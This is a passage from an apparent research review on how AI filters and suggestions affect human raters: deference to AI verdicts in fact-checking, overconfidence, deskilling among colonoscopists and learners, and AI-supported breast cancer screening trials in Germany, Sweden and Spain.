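If the effects stayed the same size, this display would lower accuracy on any queue where the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. It would raise accuracy by about 11 points on a stream where the AI was right 87.7% of the time. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because raters already get many of the easy cases right without help. Even so, a company that tested the display on its whole stream could conclude that it worked well and then install it on a queue where it had no effect.

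Raters don't seem to defer out of laziness. Every kind of help made them slower. The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus equal to an hour's pay for anyone at least 80% accurate. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed the wrong verdicts as much as before. If they had been saving effort, the money should have made them more careful. They may have found the AI's arguments convincing.

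### Help that loses its value

The study's highest result came from repeating the quotations condition with 264 people and combining several answers per sentence. The majority answer was right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided raters in the first round. People who had taken part before could join the repeat, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

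A later round supports this suspicion. By then the raters had more fact-checking experience, some of it from other teams' projects. Unaided individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round, and 74.1% of the 280, up from 67.3%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's confident answers gave 90.3%, and the result was practically the same with quotations (90.5%).

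The full display of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered practised raters' accuracy to 70.0% of the 280 sentences, about four points below that of practised raters who saw nothing. This is stronger evidence of too much deference than the earlier drop on wrong verdicts, because overall accuracy includes the gains from the display as well as the losses.

This may be because the raters had improved, while the AI was still right on 60.5% of these sentences. A rater who is right 74.1% of the time would be right in about 65% of disagreements with the AI, up from 57%, so deferring to it would more often replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

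The results are averages for each round's participants and do not follow individuals, so the average would rise if weaker raters lost interest and left, even if no one improved. The AI also stayed the same, whereas a company would probably update its filter as its raters gained experience. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best kind of help is a "moving target". A display chosen during a pilot with new staff could be reducing the same staff's accuracy a year later.

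### People who trust themselves too much

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave an AI's prediction too little weight rather than too much. The August 2026 version describes two experiments on statements drawn from Wikipedia, such as claims about people and places. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates to be well calibrated.

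In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's estimate, could search the web, and learned the right answer after each judgement. Write *x* for the estimate and *V*(*x*) for the share of statements people judged correctly when they saw it. Under the learning-to-defer rule, a person should decide only when that share is at least the AI's own chance of being right:

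*V*(*x*) ≥ max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time and the AI could do no better than chance. People were also more accurate than the AI for estimates between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, so the totals don't show that each was clearly better on a different group of statements.

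The shape of *V* also shows whether raters benefit from seeing the estimate for each case. If *V* is a straight line over the cases in the queue, raters who see only the average estimate will do as well as those who see each one. The more the curve bends upwards at the ends, the more the separate estimates help. The curve was nearly flat in the range where people should decide, so the researchers predicted that showing the estimates there would add almost nothing.

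This reasoning assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A second experiment tested the prediction with different people, who each judged 40 statements.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's estimate? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.7% |
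| The AI decides when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% |

People who did not see the estimates knew only what share of the statements in their set was true. When people decided every statement, seeing the estimates raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. When they decided only the statements the AI was not confident about, the gain was 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A company could leave the estimates off the queue with almost no loss of accuracy.

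The estimates did no harm on the queue either, unlike the verdicts in the Gemini study. An estimate of 55% gives a rater very little to defer to. Jain and colleagues' raters saw a definite verdict and a page of argument for it, even when the AI's runs had split almost evenly. In both studies, the AI's conclusion added little on uncertain cases. The form in which raters saw it may explain why showing it did harm in only one of them.

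The second experiment also shows where complacency is likely. When the estimate was above 75%, people who could see it spent about seven seconds less on each statement than people who could not. When it was between 25% and 75%, they spent only about one second less, a difference that could be due to chance. People saved time mostly on statements that a filter would not have shown them.

### Overconfidence or distrust

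People can underuse an AI because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combine the AI's estimate *x* with their own evidence *s*, which is the probability that a statement is true given only what the person has found out. A simple version of the model is

logit(*p*) = *b* logit(*x*) + *c* logit(*s*),

where *p* is the person's final probability and logit is the logarithm of the odds. If true and false are equally likely at the start and the two sources are independent, an ideal judge has *b* = *c* = 1. The fact-checkers had *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 1.6. They gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much.

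Suppose the AI gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, while the person's own evidence properly supports 70%. An ideal judge would combine these into about 37% and answer "false". The fact-checkers' weights give about 56%, so they would answer "true".

The researchers estimate that removing the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when people decided everything with the AI's help, while removing the distrust of AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The overconfidence also showed in the raw answers, where 29% of the statements that people in the first experiment said were certainly false were true.

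This fits the earlier evidence that people stay too confident when questions get harder. It also suggests that a campaign to build trust in the software would not have helped these raters much, because they needed to learn how often their own evidence misled them.

Professionals may err for a different reason. In a 2023 study of radiologists by some of the same researchers, the weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologist's own evidence. In the example above, those weights would give about 59%, which leads to the same wrong answer, but mainly because the radiologists discounted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

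That seems to conflict with Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists often gave the wrong category when the suggestion was wrong. But someone can give advice too little weight on average and still make some serious mistakes by following it. The two studies also used different images and kinds of advice. It would be unwise to assume that a team of raters defers too much or too little without testing them on their own queue.

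### A stronger model and a smaller queue

Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 with GPT-4o, then a leading model. They later estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. To do this, they tested both models on 5,000 statements and assumed that people would respond to a given estimate as they had in the first experiment.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
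|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but this would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of these statements lie near the edge of the range where people are better than the AI, so human judgement adds little. If people made all the decisions with the newer model's help, accuracy would be more than three points lower than if the AI worked alone, because they would overrule too many of its correct answers.

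These figures probably understate how good the newer model is. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its supposed errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The same faulty answers would count against people who judged those statements correctly.

The estimate also assumes that the raters' behavior would not change. They did not see GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates, and a rater who knows that a much better model is uncertain might search harder or give up sooner. Because the gain is small, if raters on such a queue became even slightly less accurate, through deference or for any other reason, sending them the cases would no longer be worth the cost to a company.

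### Telling raters that the machine was unsure

Raters may not know that a case was sent to them because the model was uncertain about it. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), tested whether telling them makes a difference. They used photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, whose motion-triggered cameras take many pictures with no animal in them. A model filtered out images it classified as blank and sent the uncertain ones to people, who decided whether an animal was there. Some animals were tiny shapes on the horizon. The researchers set the filter's thresholds to maximize the combined system's accuracy while limiting the share of images that people had to check.

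The study varied whether people were told that the AI had deferred the image to them and whether they saw the AI's prediction. People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. Knowing about the deferral may have encouraged them to search the image more carefully, and without a prediction they had no answer to fall back on.

The result is consistent with the fact-checking studies' finding that raters have little to gain from the machine's answer on a case it couldn't settle. It also shows that people can label the same image differently depending on the on-screen message about the filter. A platform could easily add such a message. But if the machine deferred every case in the queue, the message would never change, and raters might stop noticing it.

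## Whether skills fade or never form

A rater who ignores every suggestion from the machine can still lose skill, because the filter removes most of the cases that person used to practise on. A moderator who worked on the whole stream for five years before the filter arrived knows what ordinary posts look like but may forget, while a colleague who joined afterwards may never learn. A manager who tracks each person's results over time could miss the newer moderator's lack of skill altogether, because there is no earlier, higher score to compare against.

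### What raters stop practising

On a filtered queue, raters get little practice at recognising ordinary cases, such as a plain threat or a mammogram of a healthy breast. They also have less reason to work fast. Suppose the filter breaks down and 8,000 easy posts return to the team. Raters who clear an easy post in 5 seconds would need about 11 hours of work to review them all, while raters who have become used to spending 20 seconds on every post would need about 44.

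Knowledge of the normal range may fade too. A radiologist learns how much healthy breasts vary by looking at thousands of normal mammograms. If software clears most of the healthy images, the healthy ones left are mainly those that look odd, and the radiologist may come to think of them as typical.

Raters now spend the whole day on difficult cases. If practice improves judgement, they should get better at these cases, which are the only ones the organisation still needs them for. In the Google DeepMind study, practised fact-checkers were more accurate than beginners on the sentences the AI had deferred. But a rater's d′ could rise on hard cases while it falls on ordinary ones, and a test that uses only cases from the queue would then show only the improvement.

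### Polish doctors with the software switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

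*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they installed detection software at the end of 2021. The software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Once installed, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The comparison covers 795 examinations from the three months before installation and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

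The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The doctors found roughly 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline, but the adenomas the doctors stopped finding were probably the less dangerous kind.

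The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate of the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and that of the 14 male doctors from 25.2% to 22.4%. On these figures, the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Budzyń and colleagues advise caution about results for individual doctors, because many did few examinations.

### Objections and replies

The main result compares the periods before and after the installation, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. The on and off days divide only the patients who came after the installation, so they don't make this comparison randomised.

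After the installation, 45.4% of patients were men, up from 38.0%, and more patients had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that both changes should have raised the detection rate. However, the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The study adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remain. She adds that the study does not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

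The workload is a bigger problem. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even without the software. The study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, so nobody can check whether they hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits.

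Budzyń and colleagues had themselves raised the issue of workload. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. That could have changed the mix of patients as well as the pace of work.

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI. That is lower than the 28.4% they had found without software before the installation, although the difference could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34%. More pressure or different patients could explain the lower rate, since either would reduce detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain it, if the doctors had begun to search less carefully all the time.

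In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same main title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but prefer to call it "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on the software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong.

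In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish team called its work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for well-designed trials. The team agreed with another critic that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and take more mental effort to detect. The original detection rate did not include these lesions.

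### Norway and Japan

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

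| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two countries counted different things, so the rows show changes over time, not who was better. In Norway, neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but allows a fall of about five percentage points. Three of these six doctors got worse and three got better, which could be chance alone.

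Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who expect to have the software again soon may search less carefully without it, and the habit may disappear once the software has gone. If so, the Polish result shows a temporary change in effort more than a loss of ability.

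A Japanese study is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years as they did colonoscopies with and without AI. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving when they worked without the software, and the others showed no significant change. These doctors also expected help on many examinations, but their unaided detection did not decline.

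The Japanese result has its own weaknesses. The study did not assign patients at random, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), point out that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without the software but only 0.7% with it. They suggest that the software's markings may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were few cancers (31 against 16), that the cancers were about 2 cm across and hard to overlook, and that the groups of patients probably differed in ways nobody measured. They found no sign of deskilling but consider the existing studies too varied for a firm conclusion.

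The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors bear on whether skills form at all. These trainees found more polyps with the software, and afterwards did no worse without it than at the start. But an average of about 17 months passed between their two unaided periods, and one might expect trainees to improve in that time. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before (odds ratio 1.03), though this figure doesn't adjust for changes in the patients. The trainees may already have learned most of what they were going to learn, or the software may have slowed their learning. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, which is too few to settle the question.

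The results of a small Polish study on training are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six doctors, some of whom had trained with detection software. Those doctors went on to perform better colonoscopies than the others, but in such a small group, a difference in talent could also explain the result.

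The colonoscopy studies do not closely resemble a human queue. Detection software adds marks to the picture but leaves every patient with the doctor, who still sees healthy bowels all day, so there is no reason for knowledge of the normal range to fade. A moderator's filter removes the ordinary cases and may not mark the rest. The studies are more useful for judging what happens to raters who see the machine's suggestions on some days and must work without them on others.

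### What pilots and accountants forgot

In their reply, the Polish doctors compared their finding with research on airline pilots, whose manual skills had weakened with heavy use of automation. They cited Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), who asked pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with less recent practice strayed further from the ideal path. These included long-haul crews, who make far fewer landings than short-haul crews. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared different groups of pilots, and their results show the effect of too little practice, whether it comes from automation or long routes.

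Some skills survive lack of practice better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually removed the automation. Most of the pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who kept following the flight mentally while the automation flew retained these skills better.

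If raters are like pilots, an experienced moderator would still recognise a plain threat years after the filter started handling such posts. The moderator might be slower to notice a problem with the stream as a whole, such as a new kind of scam among the posts the filter clears. Pilots' conditions are milder in one respect, because they watch the automation while it works, whereas a moderator on a filtered queue never sees the posts the filter settles.

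A case from accounting is a closer match, because the software did its share of the work out of sight. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) describes a firm that gave up a program for managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The accountants had used it for years, and nobody had noticed that they were losing skills. When it was gone, they found they could no longer do parts of the job it had done for them, and they had to relearn the work.

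The accountants' other duties had given them no practice at the missing part of the work, just as hard posts may give a moderator little practice at easy ones. But the study covered only one firm and relied on what people there told the researchers. It had no test scores from before the program arrived, so it can't show how much skill the accountants had lost or whether newer staff had ever had it. Judging an easy post is also much simpler than fixed-asset accounting, so a moderator would probably need less time to relearn it.

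### Learning with an answer at hand

Experiments on learners can show whether machine help keeps a skill from forming. In a randomised trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Using the assistant did not make them significantly faster.

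Engineers were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, so the assistant very probably caused the lower average. The trial is weaker evidence about why. Screen recordings showed that those who handed the work to the AI scored lowest, while those who used it in a more engaged way, for instance to understand the code, learned more. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise programming, notes that only the average difference rests on random assignment. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who delegated may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

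Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) sets several of them side by side:

| Trial | Participants | Result without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Quiz scores 17 points lower |
| Liu et al. | 1,222 | Worse by about 0.42 standard deviations |
| Fan et al. | 117 | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Better by 0.27 standard deviations |

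Most of the gain in Contractor and Reyes's trial lasted at least a week. Its participants gained most if they asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. In Liu et al.'s trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons also depend on what participants chose to do, but they agree with the screen recordings.

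*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the price of AI help. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available at a high price, at a low price or not at all, and then alone again. Between the two solo rounds, scores rose by 1.95 points for people who had no AI, 1.66 for those offered expensive AI and 1.32 for those offered cheap AI. This order would be expected if each request for help replaced some practice, but the evidence is weak because chance could fairly easily have produced the gap between 1.95 and 1.32.

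In all these experiments, the machine could answer the same question the learner was working on. A queue where each post arrives with a suggested label is similar, and a new moderator who simply accepts the suggestions would be in the position of the engineers who delegated. On a queue without suggestions, the moderator has to work out every label alone, as the unaided groups did. The worry there is that the moderator never sees the posts that automation handles.

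### Easy cases, hard cases and new raters

A new rater on a filtered queue learns the job almost entirely from hard cases. Hornsby and Love (2014) tested the opposite arrangement in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, teaching people to sort mammograms into normal and tumorous. One group practised only on images that an earlier test had shown to be fairly unambiguous, and the other practised on a representative range. When both groups then judged images of all kinds, the group trained on the easy ones was more accurate.

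Hornsby and Love attribute this to how memory works. Someone who judges a new image recalls a few similar ones and goes by what those turned out to be. An ambiguous image in memory can mislead because it looks like one category but belongs to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person recalls three images and follows the majority. If each image points to the right answer 95% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time. At 70%, the majority is right only about 78% of the time. A rater who has seen only the images a filter rejects would have mostly these less reliable ones to recall.

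The group that trained only on easy images had difficulty with images that were very unlike anything in its training. Raters who train only on hard cases could have the same difficulty with ordinary ones, but this is an inference, because the experiment had no group that trained only on hard images.

A skin cancer experiment compared the two orders directly. Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, first had to decide which pictures of moles and other marks were hard. They asked people which pictures looked alike, estimated from the answers the similarity *s* of any two pictures, and defined the ease of picture *i* as

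ease(*i*) = Σ<sub>same category</sub> *s*(*i*, *j*) / Σ<sub>all other pictures</sub> *s*(*i*, *k*).

A picture is easy if most of the pictures it resembles belong to its own category. On this measure, the easiest third of the training pictures averaged 0.72. The hardest pictures of harmless marks averaged 0.43, so they looked more like melanomas than like other harmless marks. A filter that sends people the cases it is unsure about would tend to send pictures like these, as long as the software and people find the same pictures similar.

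Sixty-two students then practised on 96 pictures and saw the right answer after each one. Half began with the easy pictures and ended with the hard ones, and the other half did the reverse. Both groups improved by about the same amount overall. In the middle stage, when everyone worked on the same medium-difficulty pictures, those who had begun with easy ones did better.

Two weeks later, the students who had started with easy pictures had lost less accuracy than the other group on easy and medium pictures, and about the same amount on hard ones. Part of that difference may reflect the timing of practice rather than better retention. The other group had practised on easy pictures just before the first test, which may have given it a temporary advantage on them.

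Starting with hard cases sometimes works better than starting with easy ones. Roads and colleagues cite an experiment by Spiering and Ashby in which people sorted striped patterns by the width and angle of the stripes together. Those who began with hard patterns learned faster, perhaps because they soon found that no rule based on a single feature would work. When a simple verbal rule defined the categories, the order made no difference. A moderator enforcing a ban on a named symbol might therefore lose little by starting on a filtered queue, while one who has to weigh tone, target and context could be helped or harmed. In much of the other research Roads and colleagues review, people and animals who moved from easy to hard items did better than those who trained only on hard ones.

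The students who began with hard pictures eventually saw easy ones too, but a new rater on a filtered queue may not. The most relevant experiment for that situation used X-rays of plastic blocks. In *Design of training schedules for medical-image readers*, Davies, Roling and colleagues (1996) asked people to find the dark spot left by a drilled hole. One group searched easy images for four days and switched to difficult ones on the last day, and the other did the opposite. Both groups improved with practice. Some of the skill gained on easy images carried over to difficult ones, but training on difficult images gave no initial advantage on easy ones.

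This supports the prediction that raters get better at hard cases, and also the worry that the improvement doesn't carry over to easy ones. Davies and colleagues' second group had no head start on easy images but may still have done well on them, since easy images may need little training. Looking for one kind of spot for four days is also very different from judging posts for a year. But if the result holds for moderators, someone who has worked only on the queue would be no better prepared than a beginner to label the ordinary posts in an audit sample.

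## What cancer screening programmes show

Most of the experiments described so far scored people on a few dozen or a few hundred cases, and a wrong answer usually hurt nobody. Breast screening programmes read hundreds of thousands of mammograms and learn within a few years which women had cancer. If software made radiologists careless or moved their thresholds, a programme might find fewer cancers or recall more healthy women for further tests. The largest studies found more cancers with AI and had mixed results on recalls. But nearly all of them kept radiologists reading the low-risk mammograms that a filter would remove.

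### Germany's PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, they and a head radiologist decided together whether to recall the woman.

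The 119 radiologists could use their ordinary software or a viewer from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff helped run the study. Vara's AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and left most of the others unclassified. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if a radiologist had first judged the examination normal. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the Vara viewer.

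After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The alerts may account for most of the extra cancers. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 AI-supported examinations. The higher detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the radiologists' own reading improved. The radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not deferring automatically, but nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right.

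Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those with an alert. The short times on examinations tagged normal could reflect complacency, but most healthy breasts are also quicker to read. The researchers could not time the control group, so they had no reading times for comparison.

Complacent readers would miss cancers in examinations that the software had tagged normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these examinations, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where both readers used their ordinary software, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. Complacency would produce a gap in this direction, but the comparison rests on 45 cancers and is not adjusted for differences between the groups. Some control readers may also have seen the tag before they chose which software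 to use. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with examinations tagged normal (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which simple deference would not explain.

### How the choice of viewer biased the groups

Nobody assigned the examinations to the two groups at random. Radiologists could already see the normal tags in the worklist, and some read the tagged examinations one after another in the Vara viewer, then switched to their ordinary software for the others. They switched because their annotations did not carry over well between viewers when they met colleagues to discuss a suspicious case, and because for part of the study the Vara viewer could not enlarge all four images at once.

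This habit moved cancers into the control group. Across the whole study, radiologists found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged normal and 14.2 per 1,000 examinations without that tag, so a group with more untagged examinations would contain more cancers whatever the software did.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. They first estimated *e*, the probability that a particular set of radiologists would use Vara's AI viewer for an examination, given whether the examination was tagged normal. They then counted each AI-supported examination as 1 − *e* and each control examination as *e*. If a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 90% of their examinations tagged normal, each of those would count as 0.1, and each normal-tagged examination they read elsewhere would count as 0.9. This gives both groups the same balance of radiologists and tags.

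| | With AI, per 1,000 | Without AI, per 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The weighting more than doubled the advantage in detection and turned a large rise in recalls into a slight fall, so the main results depend heavily on it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the difference shrank to 0.8%, which is reassuring. But the weights cannot correct for reasons for choosing a viewer that neither the tag nor the radiologist's identity captures. For example, a radiologist who noticed a faint shadow on a tagged examination might have reopened it in the viewer with the better zoom.

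Reading in the control group was not quite ordinary either. A radiologist who had already cleared the tagged examinations was knowingly working through something like a human queue.

### Sweden's randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women to two groups at random. In one group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologists also saw the software's marks on the image. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

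*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. By the usual formula, d′ for the whole procedure was about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without, so a shift in threshold alone could not explain the gain. Screening with AI also needed 44% fewer readings.

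The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has found nothing. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers set in advance, but does not establish a decrease.

The sensitivity figures suggest a larger benefit from AI than the interval cancer figures do. The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a gain of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm, but detecting either kind raises sensitivity.

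MASAI is stronger evidence than PRAIM about whether AI helps a programme, because it used random assignment. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of each kind. They found 22% more cancers with AI in the non-randomised studies and 13% more in three randomised or paired trials, where the interval included no gain. They point out that confounding would produce this pattern.

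### If nobody read the low-risk mammograms

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The calculation removes every recall and every cancer among the tagged examinations and leaves all other readings unchanged. It therefore assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining mammograms the same way after months of seeing nothing else.

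Prevalence in the queue would rise modestly, from 6.2 to 14.2 detected cancers per 1,000, so a radiologist would still see about 70 women without cancer for each one with it. For a rater with a d′ of 2.4, the best criterion would fall by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with about 2.1 if prevalence rose to 50%, as in the Karolinska experiment. The effect in that study is therefore probably larger than the shift a screening filter would cause in radiologists' thresholds.

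Even a small change in the readers could decide whether skipping mammograms is safe. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, applied a risk model to 114,229 old mammograms from one American centre. Write *E* for the cancers that the software would dismiss but radiologists had caught, *H* for the cancers that it would keep but radiologists had missed, and *r* for the share of *H* that radiologists would newly catch in the smaller queue. The number of additional missed cancers is

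*E* − *rH*.

If the software dismissed 75% of the mammograms, *E* would be 141 and *H* would be 66, so even perfect reading of the rest would leave 75 more missed cancers than before. If it dismissed 36%, *E* would be 30 and *H* would be 129, and the programme would miss the same number of cancers as before if radiologists caught 23% of the cancers they used to miss. Bernstein and colleagues use 30% as an illustration and say that the true rate is unknown.

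They expect readers of a smaller queue with a higher proportion of cancers to find more cancers and to recall more healthy women. Their formula does not account for readers getting worse. In the 36% case, radiologists had caught 686 of the cancers that the software would keep in the queue. If they began to miss 5% of those and caught none of the others, the programme would miss about 64 more cancers instead of 30.

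The Spanish AITIC trial comes closest to a live test. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, each of 31,301 women in Córdoba had her examination assessed in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, the software classified 19,917 low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with its help.

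The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 without it. But the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which did not meet the trial's criterion for being no worse. The examinations that radiologists did not read included 11 cancers.

Cancers made up about 2% of the queue in the AI strategy, roughly three times their share of the whole stream, so a lower threshold could explain the rise in recalls, but only a little of the rise in detection. Of the 252 cancers found by the two strategies between them, standard reading caught 79% and the AI strategy 90%. By the formula for d′, a threshold low enough to give standard reading as many false alarms as the AI strategy would have raised its detection only to about 80%. The software's help probably accounts for most of the remaining increase.

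However, AITIC did not take the ordinary cases away from the radiology unit. Its radiologists still read every low-risk mammogram for the standard strategy.

### Why recalls rise in some studies and fall in others

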